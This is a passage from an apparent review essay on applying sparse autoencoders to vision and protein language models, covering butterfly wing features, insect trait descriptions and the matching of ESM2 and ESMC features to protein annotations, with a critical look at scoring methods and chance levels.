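Layer 22 gave consistently higher selectivity than layer 24, so the researchers used it for the main test. The last layer had done better on everyday scenes, so the best layer seems to depend on the task. The researchers pooled the features of the SAEs with the best trade-offs between reconstruction and sparsity. For each pair, a co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns then judged whether each of the five most selective features matched a known diagnostic trait.

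| *H. erato* / *H. melpomene* subspecies | Trait that the features matched | Matches in top five | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* / *cythera* | Fringe of the hindwing | 3 | Two diffuse ones, possibly the shape of the red forewing patch |
| *lativitta* / *malleti* | Black bar or stripes on the hindwing | 5 | None |
| *notabilis* / *plesseni* | Position of the red forewing patch | 4 | One on the upper white patch of the forewing |

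The top feature matched a known trait in all three pairs, as did 60 to 100% of the top five features. The judging was fairly strict, because the expert did not count the two diffuse features in the first pair even though the shape of the red patch is also a known trait for that pair.

The twelve matches cover only three traits, one per pair. Several SAEs trained on the same photographs often learn nearly the same feature, so pooling their features fills the top of the list with near-copies. A biologist reading the top five for *lativitta* and *malleti* would have seen the same hindwing bar five times. Merging features that fire on the same patches before ranking would leave more room for other traits.

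Among the photographs labelled *H. melpomene*, the one that most strongly activated one SAE's most selective feature for the same pair was a mislabelled *H. erato*. The feature had responded to the wing. Sorting photographs by a selective feature could therefore help find labelling errors with little effort. This collection may well contain more of them, because its curators, Lawrence and Campolongo (2024), list label correction as a remaining step in *Heliconius Collection Cambridge Butterfly*.

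The white forewing patch is the only result in the table that could be new, and the rest are rediscoveries. Beattie and colleagues say that no diagnostic trait is well documented for that part of the wing in this pair. They do not present the patch as a discovery, and it is at most a candidate because it rests on one feature that one expert has examined.

Twelve out of fifteen is also hard to interpret. A *Heliconius* wing has a handful of coloured areas, and the documented differences involve several of them, so even a randomly chosen wing feature would sometimes match. If the expert had also judged some features from the middle of the ranking, without knowing which were which, we could compare the match rates of the two groups.

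Both the choice of layer and the ranking of features depended on subspecies names. The ranking score can vary with the research question. For example, researchers looking for a blood marker of Alzheimer's disease ranked features with a disease classifier.

### High scores by chance

The more features a researcher ranks, the higher the best score will be by luck. In the example with seven photographs, three of them of *H. melpomene*, there are 35 ways to choose which three ranks belong to *H. melpomene*, and two of them separate the subspecies perfectly. A feature unrelated to subspecies therefore has a 2 in 35 chance of a selectivity of 1. Out of 16,384 such features, about 940 would reach that score.

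More photographs help a great deal. For an uninformative feature without ties, the selectivity before taking the absolute value averages 0 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{3\,n_1 n_2}}$$

If a feature is unrelated to subspecies, its score has a standard deviation of 0.15 with 30 photographs of each subspecies and 0.047 with 300. Among 16,384 independent features of this kind, the top score is expected to be about four standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.6 with 30 photographs per subspecies and about 0.19 with 300. The size of the smaller group matters most, so with 30 photographs of one subspecies and 300 of the other, the expected top score is still about 0.45.

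Searching several dictionaries at once raises the top score expected by chance only slightly. With 30 photographs per subspecies, having four times as many independent features raises it from about 0.6 to 0.64. Real SAE features are correlated, and many have a maximum of exactly zero on many photographs, which creates ties. Correlation and ties both generally lower the chance level somewhat.

Beattie and colleagues do not report how many photographs they had of each subspecies, so readers cannot calculate the chance level. The dataset that Ramirez and colleagues drew from the same collection averages 191 photographs per subspecies, which would put the chance level near 0.24. But that dataset is unbalanced, so a rare subspecies could have far fewer.

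One remedy is to rank the features on some butterflies and score the top-ranked features again on others. With 30 new photographs of each subspecies, a feature that scored 0.6 by luck would fall to about 0.12 on average, while a real difference would mostly remain.

The split has to be by specimen. The collection has 29,134 *Heliconius* photographs of 10,086 specimens, because the photographers took several views, saved the same shot in two file formats and sometimes photographed a butterfly again later. If photographs of one butterfly end up on both sides of the split, the second test partly repeats the first. Repeated photographs also make the sample look larger than it is, so a high score that arose by chance looks more convincing.

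A permutation test does not require setting any butterflies aside. The researcher shuffles the subspecies names among the specimens, recomputes the selectivity of every feature and records the highest value. After a thousand shuffles, the 95th percentile of those highest values is the threshold a feature must exceed before its selectivity is unlikely to be due to chance. The test accounts for correlated features, ties and unequal group sizes because the shuffled data have them too. It also takes little compute, since the feature strengths stay the same in every shuffle.

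Beattie and colleagues report neither test. I doubt either would overturn their main result, because chance would be unlikely to put a documented trait at the top for all three pairs. Field knowledge provides the independent check. The similar features they found in several SAEs are less reassuring, because they ranked those SAEs on the same photographs, and an accidental difference between the photographed butterflies could appear in all of them. No field knowledge exists for the white forewing patch, so a claim about it would need new specimens.

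Neither test rules out real differences between the images that are unrelated to the butterflies. Lawrence and Campolongo warn that some subspecies may have been photographed differently. Backgrounds are often grey or lime green, and some pictures include a ruler or a colour chart. A feature for lime green could separate two subspecies very well, pass a permutation test and still separate them in other specimens from the same collection.

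Ramirez and colleagues replaced every background with black before training. Beattie and colleagues describe resizing their images but do not mention replacing the backgrounds. The expert attributed none of the top fifteen features to the background, so the problem does not seem to have affected the published examples. Someone searching further down the list should check where each feature fires, and could limit the shuffling of subspecies names to photographs from the same source.

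### Describing insect traits automatically

An expert can judge fifteen features, but not the differences among hundreds of species. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to describe these differences. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on DINOv2 activations for all the images in BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect photographs. The later steps use only the 9.2% of images that have a species name.

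For each species, the method counts the images in which a feature fires above a fixed strength and divides that number by the total count for all features in that species. It does the same for the whole genus. It keeps a feature for a species if the feature's share in the genus is above a threshold and its share in the species is higher still. It then draws red boxes around the patches where the chosen features fire. The vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives three such images of the species and lists the visible traits they have in common.

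The stated aim is to find features that fire strongly for one species and hardly at all for its close relatives. The published rule is much weaker. It only requires a feature to be common in the genus and to have a larger share of the count in the species than in the genus as a whole, by any margin. If a leg feature accounts for 1.1% of the count in one species and 1.0% in its only relative, it passes for the first species. The share for a genus is a weighted average of the shares for its species, so every sufficiently common feature passes for at least one species unless all the shares are equal. The rule also has no significance test.

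The resulting dataset, BIOSCAN-Traits, has 80,800 descriptions of 19,100 images, covering 736 species in 417 genera. In a trial with 1,000 input images, raising the threshold from 0.3% to 1% reduced the number of descriptions from 7,897 to 20.

Some of the features are clearly anatomical. The paper shows one that fires on wings, another on antennae and another where the leg joins the body. The descriptions are less specific. Two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, both received "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", which is probably true of both but also fits many other spiders.

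Three experts who co-wrote the paper rated 30 descriptions from each version of the method from 1 to 5. With three images per prompt, the average rating was 3.91 with the SAE's boxes and 3.15 without them. If the reported spreads are across descriptions, the gap is about four standard errors, so the small sample is not the main problem.

The model had a different task in each version, though. Without boxes, the prompt asked it to go through the head, thorax, abdomen, legs, wings and antennae, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. With boxes, the answer was often a single phrase about a leg. Descriptions score well on the rating scale if they name the right part and get its visible traits right, so a short, safe description does well. The leg description above is the scale's example of a 5. The experiments do not include a comparison with boxes placed at random on the animal, which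 would be needed to find out whether the SAE's choice of region matters.

The benefit of the boxes also depends on the vision-language model. With the stricter threshold, boxes raised the rating of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 3.15 to 3.58, but raised the rating of the 7-billion-parameter version only from 2.85 to 2.90. GPT-5 mini with boxes had the highest rating, 4.04.

Even good models describe traits that are not there. For the fly *Diplonevra nitidula*, the boxes fell on background. The small Qwen model described a transparent, slightly curved wing, and GPT-5 mini described a wing, legs and a glossy body. Only the large Qwen model answered that the regions had no visible trait in common. In other cases the model named the right part but got a detail wrong, such as calling a leg translucent. In others it could not name the part and wrote "thin, elongated structure". A rating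 of 4 allows for one minor imprecision, so if the full dataset resembles the samples, a typical description has about one flaw. Pahuja and colleagues note that they cannot measure accuracy at scale because no ground truth exists for these traits.

The paper does test whether the descriptions are useful for training. BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, was trained further on captions that combine the species name with the trait description. Its accuracy at naming species in volunteers' photographs of live insects rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on species names alone raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions account for 0.3 of the 5.1 points. BioCLIP 2 improved from 55.3% to 56.2% with the combined captions, but the paper doesn't report a names-only result for it.

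The pipeline could still save ecologists a lot of work, since measuring even a simple trait by hand takes minutes per specimen and a description costs less than half a cent. It is less suited to finding traits that nobody has described. The model is prompted to identify a body part and describe its shape, size, colour, texture and markings, so it will either describe an unfamiliar structure in familiar terms or omit it. A biologist looking for new traits would do better to look at the boxed regions instead of the descriptions.

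## Matching protein-model features to known biology

Biologists have a reference list to check protein features against, which they lack for insect traits. The curators of Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein entries, have marked binding sites, motifs and functional domains on the sequences. Proteins are therefore well suited to testing what SAE features correspond to, and how far a match depends on how researchers score it.

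A protein language model such as ESM2 reads a protein as a string of letters, one per amino acid. *The Historical Evolution and Significance of Multiple Sequence Alignment* reports that ESM2 was trained on about 65 million non-redundant sequences, in several sizes up to 15 billion parameters. Before SAEs, researchers mostly looked at its attention weights, which set how much one amino acid influences the activation of another. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strong weights in such models link amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. So these models track structure, but their attention weights don't provide a list of concepts to look through.

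### Features against Swiss-Prot labels

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features each on a very small version of ESM2, using activations from 5 million randomly chosen proteins. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers, and each layer computes 320 numbers per amino acid. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced a layer's activations, the network kept at least 98% of the predictive accuracy that it would lose if the layer were set to zero.

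For the labels, Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and split them evenly into validation and test sets. They kept the 433 concepts that occurred in more than 10 separate regions or on more than 1,500 amino acids of the validation set. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, tried five cut-offs for counting it as "on", and used the cut-off with the highest F1 for each pair of feature and concept. A pair counts as a match if its F1 is above 0.5 on both the validation and test proteins. They also trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one with the best average F1, so labels influenced the choice of SAE, as in the image experiments.

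The table gives the highest counts for any layer.

| What they scored | Number per layer | Matches | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM2 | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE features from ESM2 with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The matched concepts include zinc fingers, disulfide bonds, catalytic sites and the signal that directs a protein into mitochondria. Neurons matched disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, and a few domains, such as those of protein kinases and ABC transporters.

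The counts of 2,548 matching features and 46 matching neurons exaggerate the SAE's advantage, because it has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. About 25% of features match a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of concepts matched is a fairer comparison, and the SAE features match almost ten times as many as the neurons do. Even this comparison slightly underestimates the neurons. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, but Simon and Zou scaled each one from its minimum to its maximum and counted only high values as "on", so a neuron that drops sharply at every zinc finger would not match.

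Simon and Zou call the difference strong evidence for superposition, but I think it is weaker evidence, because ESM2's 320-dimensional space has room for 143 perpendicular directions. The model could therefore store all the matched concepts without overlap, along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Shi and colleagues' rotation example shows how every neuron would then respond to a mix of concepts.

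These figures come from the 2024 preprint and are not entirely settled. *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 features for ESM2 instead of 2,548. The preprint also reports that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features, but 2,548 out of 10,240 is 25%. Its methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two related concepts may have been counted twice.

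Even in the best layer, only about a third of the 433 concepts had a matching feature, probably partly because the model was small. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied SAEs to the 3-billion-parameter ESM2, which underlies the structure predictor ESMFold, and recovered biological concepts better than with smaller models. The InterPLM team has also released SAEs for a 650-million-parameter model. According to InterPLM's *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, these also have 10,240 features, but the model's activations have 1,280 dimensions, so there are 8 features per dimension instead of 32.

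### Counting recall by domain

A domain is a structural or functional unit of a protein. Swiss-Prot marks each domain as one long stretch, but SAE features often fire on only a few of its amino acids. Feature 7653, an extreme case, fires on two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In the test set, it fires in all 45 of these domains and nowhere else.

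Its precision is therefore 1.0. But two positions are only about 1.1% of a domain that is roughly 180 amino acids long, so its recall per amino acid is 0.011 and its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this measure, a perfect detector of tyrosine recombinases is almost worthless. Simon and Zou therefore count precision per amino acid but recall per domain:

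$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{amino acids correctly marked}}{\text{all amino acids marked}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correct mark}}{\text{all domains}}$$

Recall rises to 45 out of 45, and F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.0.

This rule makes recall very easy to achieve on long domains. A feature that fired at random on 5% of amino acids would hit a domain of 180 amino acids at least once in 99.99% of cases. Its low precision would stop it from passing, because an F1 above 0.5 requires a precision above one third even with perfect recall. The 45 recombinase domains contain about 8,200 amino acids spread over a test set of 25,000 proteins, so the random feature would have a precision well under 1%. The rule would be too lenient only for a concept that covered a third or more of all amino acids. The shuffled network had no matches under the same rule, so chance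 matches don't seem to be a problem in practice.

The rule can match a feature to a domain even if the feature fires on only part of it. Feature 7653 indicates that a protein contains a recombinase domain, but not where the domain begins or ends. The two positions where it fires may have a specific function in the enzyme, in which case "recombinase domain" is too broad a name for the feature. Several features can also match the same domain by firing on different parts of it. In the best layer, each matched concept has an average of about 18 matching features. In one group of kinase features, one fires on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, where the chemical reaction takes place, and the others fire on separate regions near the loop. Swiss-Prot gives the whole domain a single label that doesn't distinguish these parts.

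A label can also be too narrow. Three features match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on other beta barrels. The feature that scores 0.611 still passes the test for a match to these receptors, even though it detects beta barrels in general. If it fires on every receptor, its score implies that 56% of the amino acids it marks belong to something else.

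A score per domain is reasonable for checking whether the dictionary contains a feature for a concept, but it isn't enough to name the feature. Migliorini and colleagues reported recall both ways for Boltz-2, and publishing both numbers would help here too. A biologist could tell from a large gap between them that the feature marks a detail inside the domain, which may be more interesting than the domain itself.

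The held-out proteins are a weaker check than they appear. Simon and Zou describe splitting a random sample of proteins equally into two sets, but they mention no step that keeps related proteins together. Close relatives can therefore end up in both sets, so the sets may not be independent, as with repeated photographs of one butterfly. This matters most for concepts with a dozen or so examples, which may all come from similar proteins.

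### What training contributes

To test whether matches would appear even if ESM2 had learned nothing, Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each set of its weights and biases, ran the same proteins through the shuffled network, and trained and scored new SAEs on the resulting activations. None of the features matched a biological concept, though hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid.

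The amino-acid features are not surprising, because even a shuffled network receives a different input vector for each amino acid, and some of that difference presumably survives in its activations. An SAE can then give glycine its own feature even if the network has learned nothing about proteins, so a glycine feature in the trained ESM2 is no evidence of learned biology, even with an F1 of 0.995. A zinc finger feature is much better evidence. The shuffled SAEs were tuned over only 6 settings per layer instead of 20, but this is unlikely to explain a difference between 0 and 143 concepts.

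To test whether features also influence the network's predictions, Simon and Zou changed the strength of three that fire on every third amino acid in collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that spacing. They took a short sequence with one glycine, hid the amino acid three places later, and raised the features' strength on the visible glycine only. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. Raising features that fire on any glycine affected only the position where they were raised. In a longer sequence with several hidden positions, the periodic features' effect faded at around the fifth.

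This is causal evidence that these three features influence predictions in the way their activity suggests. But glycine spacing is a simple pattern, and Simon and Zou tested only a few short sequences. They chose this pattern because the result is easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether raising a kinase feature makes a protein more like a kinase.

### Features without a label

More than 80% of the features match none of the 433 concepts. Some of these unmatched features may be noise. Others may match known biology that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, since expert labels for small patterns are scarce. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, curators of the main database of short motifs in eukaryotes had catalogued only about 350 by 2025. Individual proteins can also lack labels they should have, so some of a feature's apparent false positives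 are correct.

Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 randomly chosen features without relying on the concept list. For each feature, Claude received a table of about 40 proteins with their Swiss-Prot entries, the feature's maximum strength in each protein, and the positions and types of the amino acids where the feature fired. Claude then wrote a description of what activates the feature. Simon and Zou tested each description by having Claude use it, along with the entries of other proteins, to predict the feature's maximum strength in each of those proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values.

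The median of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks because of how the proteins were chosen. A typical set has 10 proteins in which the feature is silent, 10 in which it is near its maximum, and 2 from each of the nine bands in between. If we assume that activations fall at the midpoint of each band, a guesser who knew only whether each protein activated the feature would score about 0.71. We would therefore expect a median of 0.72 if a typical description identified the right sort of protein but gave little information about how strongly the feature activates.

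The test also doesn't check whether the description is right about where in the protein the feature fires, because Claude predicts only one number per protein. Claude can also read each protein's name, family and function in its entry. For a feature that fires on nudix hydrolases, a family of enzymes, recognising the family name is nearly enough to make the prediction, and the description of one such feature scored 0.98.

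Claude has less information to work from when it describes an unfamiliar pattern. Feature 8386 fires on a hexapeptide beta helix, a coil with a six-letter repeat that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. The coil occurs in proteins with quite different functions, so their entries contain few clues, and the predictions were poorer. A motif that nobody had described would have the same problem. However, how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well Claude's description worked (a correlation of 0.11), so features outside the concept list were not generally much harder to describe. Many of them may belong to a known family whose name appears in the entry but not among the 433 concepts, as is the case for a group of features that fire on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars.

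Simon and Zou also use a check that needs neither labels nor descriptions. They took the amino acid where a feature fires most strongly in a protein and measured the feature's average strength on all amino acids within 6 ångströms of it in the predicted structure. They compared this with the average after randomly shuffling the strengths along the chain. A feature that fires on amino acids far apart in the sequence but next to each other in the folded protein is very unlikely to be noise. A biologist with 8,000 unlabelled features could reasonably start with features like this.

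### Protein families and whole-protein properties

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM2 and built InterProt, a tool for browsing the features. To count the features specific to one protein family, they found the protein that activates each feature most, looked up that protein's family, and tested whether the feature could pick out other members. A feature qualified as family-specific if its F1 score was above 0.7. Unlike Simon and Zou, they first grouped sequences that were at least 30% identical, so that near-copies could not end up in both the training and the test data.

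Many features matched known biology. One fires on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that break down penicillin, and barely responds to similar helices in other proteins. Others are general, such as one that fires on disordered regions in many protein families. SAEs with fewer active features per amino acid or with larger dictionaries had more family-specific features. The proportion of general to specific features therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings and doesn't directly measure how ESM2 organises proteins.

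Features divided even common structures by context. Adams and colleagues found separate features for the beginning of a helix, for buried helices and for helices of a certain length, but no single feature for the alpha helix in general. A biologist might find this detail useful, or might suspect the kind of feature splitting that Bussmann and colleagues saw in language models.

They then used the features to explain properties of whole proteins. They averaged each feature over the length of a protein, trained a linear probe to predict a property from the averages, and examined the features with the largest weights. The labels are coarse, as in the ranking of butterfly features by subspecies. For instance, a label gives the cell compartment where a protein is found, but not the amino acids that send it there.

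For proteins in the nucleus, the top features fire on nuclear localisation signals, short stretches rich in lysine and arginine that direct proteins into the nucleus. One feature fires on both parts of a two-part signal, even though the length of the link between them varies. For proteins that leave the cell, a top feature marks the point where the cell cuts off the export signal. These signals were already known, but Adams and colleagues argue that if nobody had known about the nuclear ones, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis about them.

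That is plausible, but the search was less blind than a real one would be, because Adams and colleagues chose which layers to discuss partly on the basis that the features there were easy to interpret or notable. Someone who didn't already know what a localisation signal looks like would have had a harder time choosing. The same probe gave a high weight to a feature that fires mostly on runs of alanine and predicts that a protein sits in the cell membrane. Adams and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects bias in the training data, a flaw in the SAE or ESM2, or an unknown mechanism. When the answer isn't already known, a researcher is more likely to get a result like this one, a correlation with several possible explanations that only an experiment can separate.

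The features found for heat stability were less interesting. In the middle layers, the strongest ones mostly recognised single amino acids. The one for glutamine, for example, predicted lower stability, and earlier research had already linked a lack of glutamine to heat tolerance. The shuffled network in InterPLM also had features for single amino acids, so a probe could probably learn much of this by counting amino acids. An earlier layer had a more useful feature, which recognised the water-repelling amino acids in the core of the protein. Because the data cover 13 species, a feature that only identified species with heat-tolerant proteins would also predict melting temperature well, and separating training and test proteins by sequence similarity would not prevent this.

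*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* fine-tuned a protein language model to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and then applied an SAE to it. Features associated with high melting temperatures fired on disulfide bonds and other known stabilising positions, but also on amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. Researchers could test these new candidates by changing one amino acid at a time. Interpreting the features still depended heavily on experts.

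Such experiments already exist in bulk for some proteins. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory measures how thousands of small changes affect a protein's function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched SAE features to annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site", then checked how changing a single amino acid affected those features. The more positions at which a change weakened a matched feature, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory. The researchers had not used these measurements to train or match the features. F1 is calculated from the annotations, so this result supports the matches in a way that a high F1 can't.

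Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, compared features with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. Most of its terms apply to a whole protein, so a match can link a feature to a function that has no marked location, but it gives no evidence about which amino acids matter. They also had Claude describe the features. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. This agrees with the family-specific features in InterProt. Simon and Zou's preprint on using SAEs on protein language models came out the year before, although the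 article calls Gujral and colleagues' work the first to do so. Gujral speaks of learning new biology from such models in the future, when they are much more powerful.

### Using labels during training

If the aim is to have a feature for every known concept, researchers could simply build the labels into the SAE. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, did this with the largest ESM2. They reserve one feature for each Gene Ontology term and leave the others to learn without labels. The training loss is

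$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first loss term is the usual reconstruction error. The second trains a classifier to predict which ontology terms apply to the protein, and the third penalises violations of the ontology's rules, such as the rule that everything in a subclass also belongs to the class above it. The classifier sets the direction that each reserved feature responds to, and reconstruction can change only how strongly the feature responds. If the classifier predicts an ontology term but the reserved feature for it is weak, the method raises that feature to the average strength of the unreserved features.

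Liu and colleagues compared methods by how well a classifier could predict Gene Ontology terms from each method's features. The linear probe in the table uses the original activations.

| Method | Uses labels to learn its features | Best F-score | Area under precision-recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | No | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | No features, only a classifier | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
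| ProtSAE | Yes | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE clearly beats the TopK SAE, but ProtSAE was trained on labels. The linear probe is the better comparison because it learns from the same kind of labels. ProtSAE scores higher than the probe on two of these measures and lower on the third, so it roughly matches an ordinary classifier while also providing features that reconstruct the activation. Some baseline scores look odd, however. SpLiCE, another method for breaking activations into concepts, has an AUC of 0.329, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The set-up may have put some baselines at a disadvantage.

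The TopK result also seems to contradict Adams and colleagues, whose SAE probes did about as well as probes on the original activations, and better for helices and strands. But the tasks are very different. Predicting a cell compartment means choosing among a few broad classes, while the Gene Ontology has thousands of terms, many of them rare. An SAE that drops faint information will lose more on Gene Ontology prediction.

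Liu and colleagues also scored individual features on 15 terms, using 5,000 proteins with each term and 5,000 without. Because half of these proteins are positive, a feature that fired on every protein would have an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.67 would be much stronger evidence of a match in InterPLM, where most concepts are rare. F1 scores from different protein studies are comparable only if the share of positives is similar.

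ProtSAE's practical advantage is that a researcher knows in advance which feature stands for "iron ion binding" and can raise it to influence the proteins that ESM2 generates. When Liu and colleagues did this for seven concepts, the new proteins had predicted structures closer to those of natural proteins with the concept. ESMFold predicted these structures, and because it is built on a version of ESM2, the predictions are not a fully independent check. Similar structure also does not guarantee the intended function.

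The rediscovery test no longer works for ProtSAE features trained on labels. If a feature has learned "iron ion binding" from labels, finding that it fires on iron-binding proteins shows that the classifier works, but is not evidence that an SAE can find such a concept unaided. Reserving features for labelled concepts also leaves fewer for everything else. The study's ontology of biological processes has 21,356 terms and the SAE has 40,000 features, so if every term has its own feature, more than half the dictionary is assigned before training begins.

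One of the paper's experiments is more informative about label-free SAEs than the main results. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error change the directions of the reserved features, reconstruction improved slightly but the prediction of terms became much worse. They also found that reconstruction relied mainly on the unreserved features unless they forced it to use the reserved ones. The directions that best reconstruct ESM2's activations therefore differ from those that best match the Gene Ontology. This fits the finding on everyday scenes that low reconstruction error is a poor guide to recognisable concepts. Liu and colleagues believe the unreserved directions mix several concepts, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they follow real distinctions missing from the ontology.

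*PLM-eXplain* separates known biology from the rest more strictly, by splitting each activation into a part that represents known, hand-picked properties of amino acids and a compressed remainder that holds whatever those properties don't describe. It is designed to explain predictions in familiar terms, but a biologist looking for something unfamiliar could train an SAE on the remainder.

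## Using protein features to annotate uncharacterised proteins

Swiss-Prot's annotations are incomplete, so researchers can use features to find proteins that may be missing a label. If a feature activates on nearly every protein with a certain label, and also on one protein without it, the unlabelled protein is a candidate for that label.

Using a feature to annotate proteins works only if the feature is specific to the label being assigned. A biologist who used one of InterPLM's general beta-barrel features to find unlabelled TonB-dependent receptors would mislabel many other beta-barrel proteins.

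Biologists already fill most gaps in protein annotation with homology search, which compares a new sequence with characterised ones and infers shared ancestry, and often shared function, from their similarity. BLAST compares sequences in pairs, while a profile search compares the new sequence with a statistical summary of a whole family, which finds more distant relatives. An SAE helps with annotation if it finds proteins that these tools miss, or finds them faster, and if laboratory tests confirm the label.

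### A missing Nudix label

Simon and Zou give the example of feature 939, which fires on a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that holds a metal ion in place in Nudix enzymes. Every protein that strongly activates the feature has a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one (accession number B2GFH1). The sequence around the activated position in B2GFH1 closely resembles the labelled motifs. Simon and Zou then looked the protein up in InterPro, which combines family and domain predictions from several databases, and found a reference to a Nudix motif.

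The resemblance adds little evidence, because it is presumably why the feature fires there. The InterPro entry is much better evidence because it does not depend on ESM2. It indicates that the protein contains a Nudix motif, but doesn't confirm the exact position. However, InterPro's entries come largely from profile searches, so homology search had probably found this motif already, and the feature only identified an annotation missing from Swiss-Prot.

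Another feature, 436, fires across about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 proteins, a family of protein-cutting enzymes. It also fired on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry lists no peptidase S1 domain, but InterPro lists one.

In a third example, a feature fires on bacterial glycosyltransferases, most of which have no marked binding sites in Swiss-Prot. One of these proteins does have marked sites, for a sugar compound and a magnesium ion, and they lie right next to the positions where the feature fires. Simon and Zou therefore proposed binding sites at the corresponding positions in the unmarked proteins. No database confirms the proposed sites, and Simon and Zou say the sites need further validation.

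They also say that false positives often turn out to be missing annotations, but they give examples rather than a rate. Someone could easily estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of unlabelled proteins that strongly activate matched features, looking each one up in other databases, and counting the confirmations.

### Checking candidates by their structure

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) presents a pipeline for describing features automatically. It compares each of 10,240 features with more than 20 sources of annotation. It also overlays the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature fires in different proteins, to check whether the feature marks a consistent shape. Finally, a language model writes a description of the feature.

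The pipeline identified at least 491 topology labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. A topology is a type of fold, defined by how a domain's helices and strands are arranged and connected. The evidence for each missing label is that the protein has a recognisable structural motif associated with that topology.

Silberg and colleagues then examined unannotated metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater. They found that 615 features, or 6% of the dictionary, also mark consistently similar structures in these proteins. They used these features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised ones, an average of about 13 per feature.

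Structural alignment is a sensible check because related proteins often keep their shape long after their sequences have diverged. But a shared fold is weak evidence of a shared function. Enzymes with the barrel-shaped TIM fold, for example, catalyse many unrelated reactions. The 491 labels describe the structure of part of a protein, and a biologist would still have to determine its function.

Hardly any metagenomic proteins have experimentally determined structures, so the alignments must rely mostly on predicted structures. If the predictions came from ESMFold, the check would not be fully independent, for the same reason as in the ProtSAE experiment.

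Confirming a match by structural alignment is limited evidence that the features are useful, because a structural search could in principle have found the same match without an SAE. The features do identify which region to align, and they make the search fast. A conventional search takes longer as the database grows, whereas this pipeline runs a protein through the model once and records which features activate.

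### The ESM Atlas

The largest project of this kind comes from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. In May 2026, it released ESMC, a successor to ESM2 trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, and the ESM Atlas, a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins (Biohub, 2026). Candido, Hayes and colleagues describe both in the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*.

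The atlas uses a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per amino acid, trained on layer 60 of the largest ESMC. That model has 6 billion parameters and 80 layers. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* gives a formula for making its features comparable. If a feature has strength $a$ in a protein, its scaled strength is

$$s = \frac{a}{a_{\max}} \ln\frac{N}{f}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is its highest strength in UniRef90, a large collection of sequences with near-duplicates merged, $N$ is the number of proteins in the collection, and $f$ is the number in which the feature fires at all. The logarithm gives rare features more weight.

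Language-model agents wrote a description of every feature. According to Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, the agents used GPT-5 to propose descriptions from Swiss-Prot proteins, then tested them on proteins they had not seen. The descriptions in the published list, *ESMC SAE Features*, need checking. For example, feature 0 fires mainly on the Nudix box, and its description names this motif correctly but gives the wrong pattern. The description has E(x)7E(x)11EE, with gaps of 7 and 11 amino acids between the glutamates (E), whereas the standard pattern, GX5EX7REUXEEXGU, has gaps of 8 and 2.

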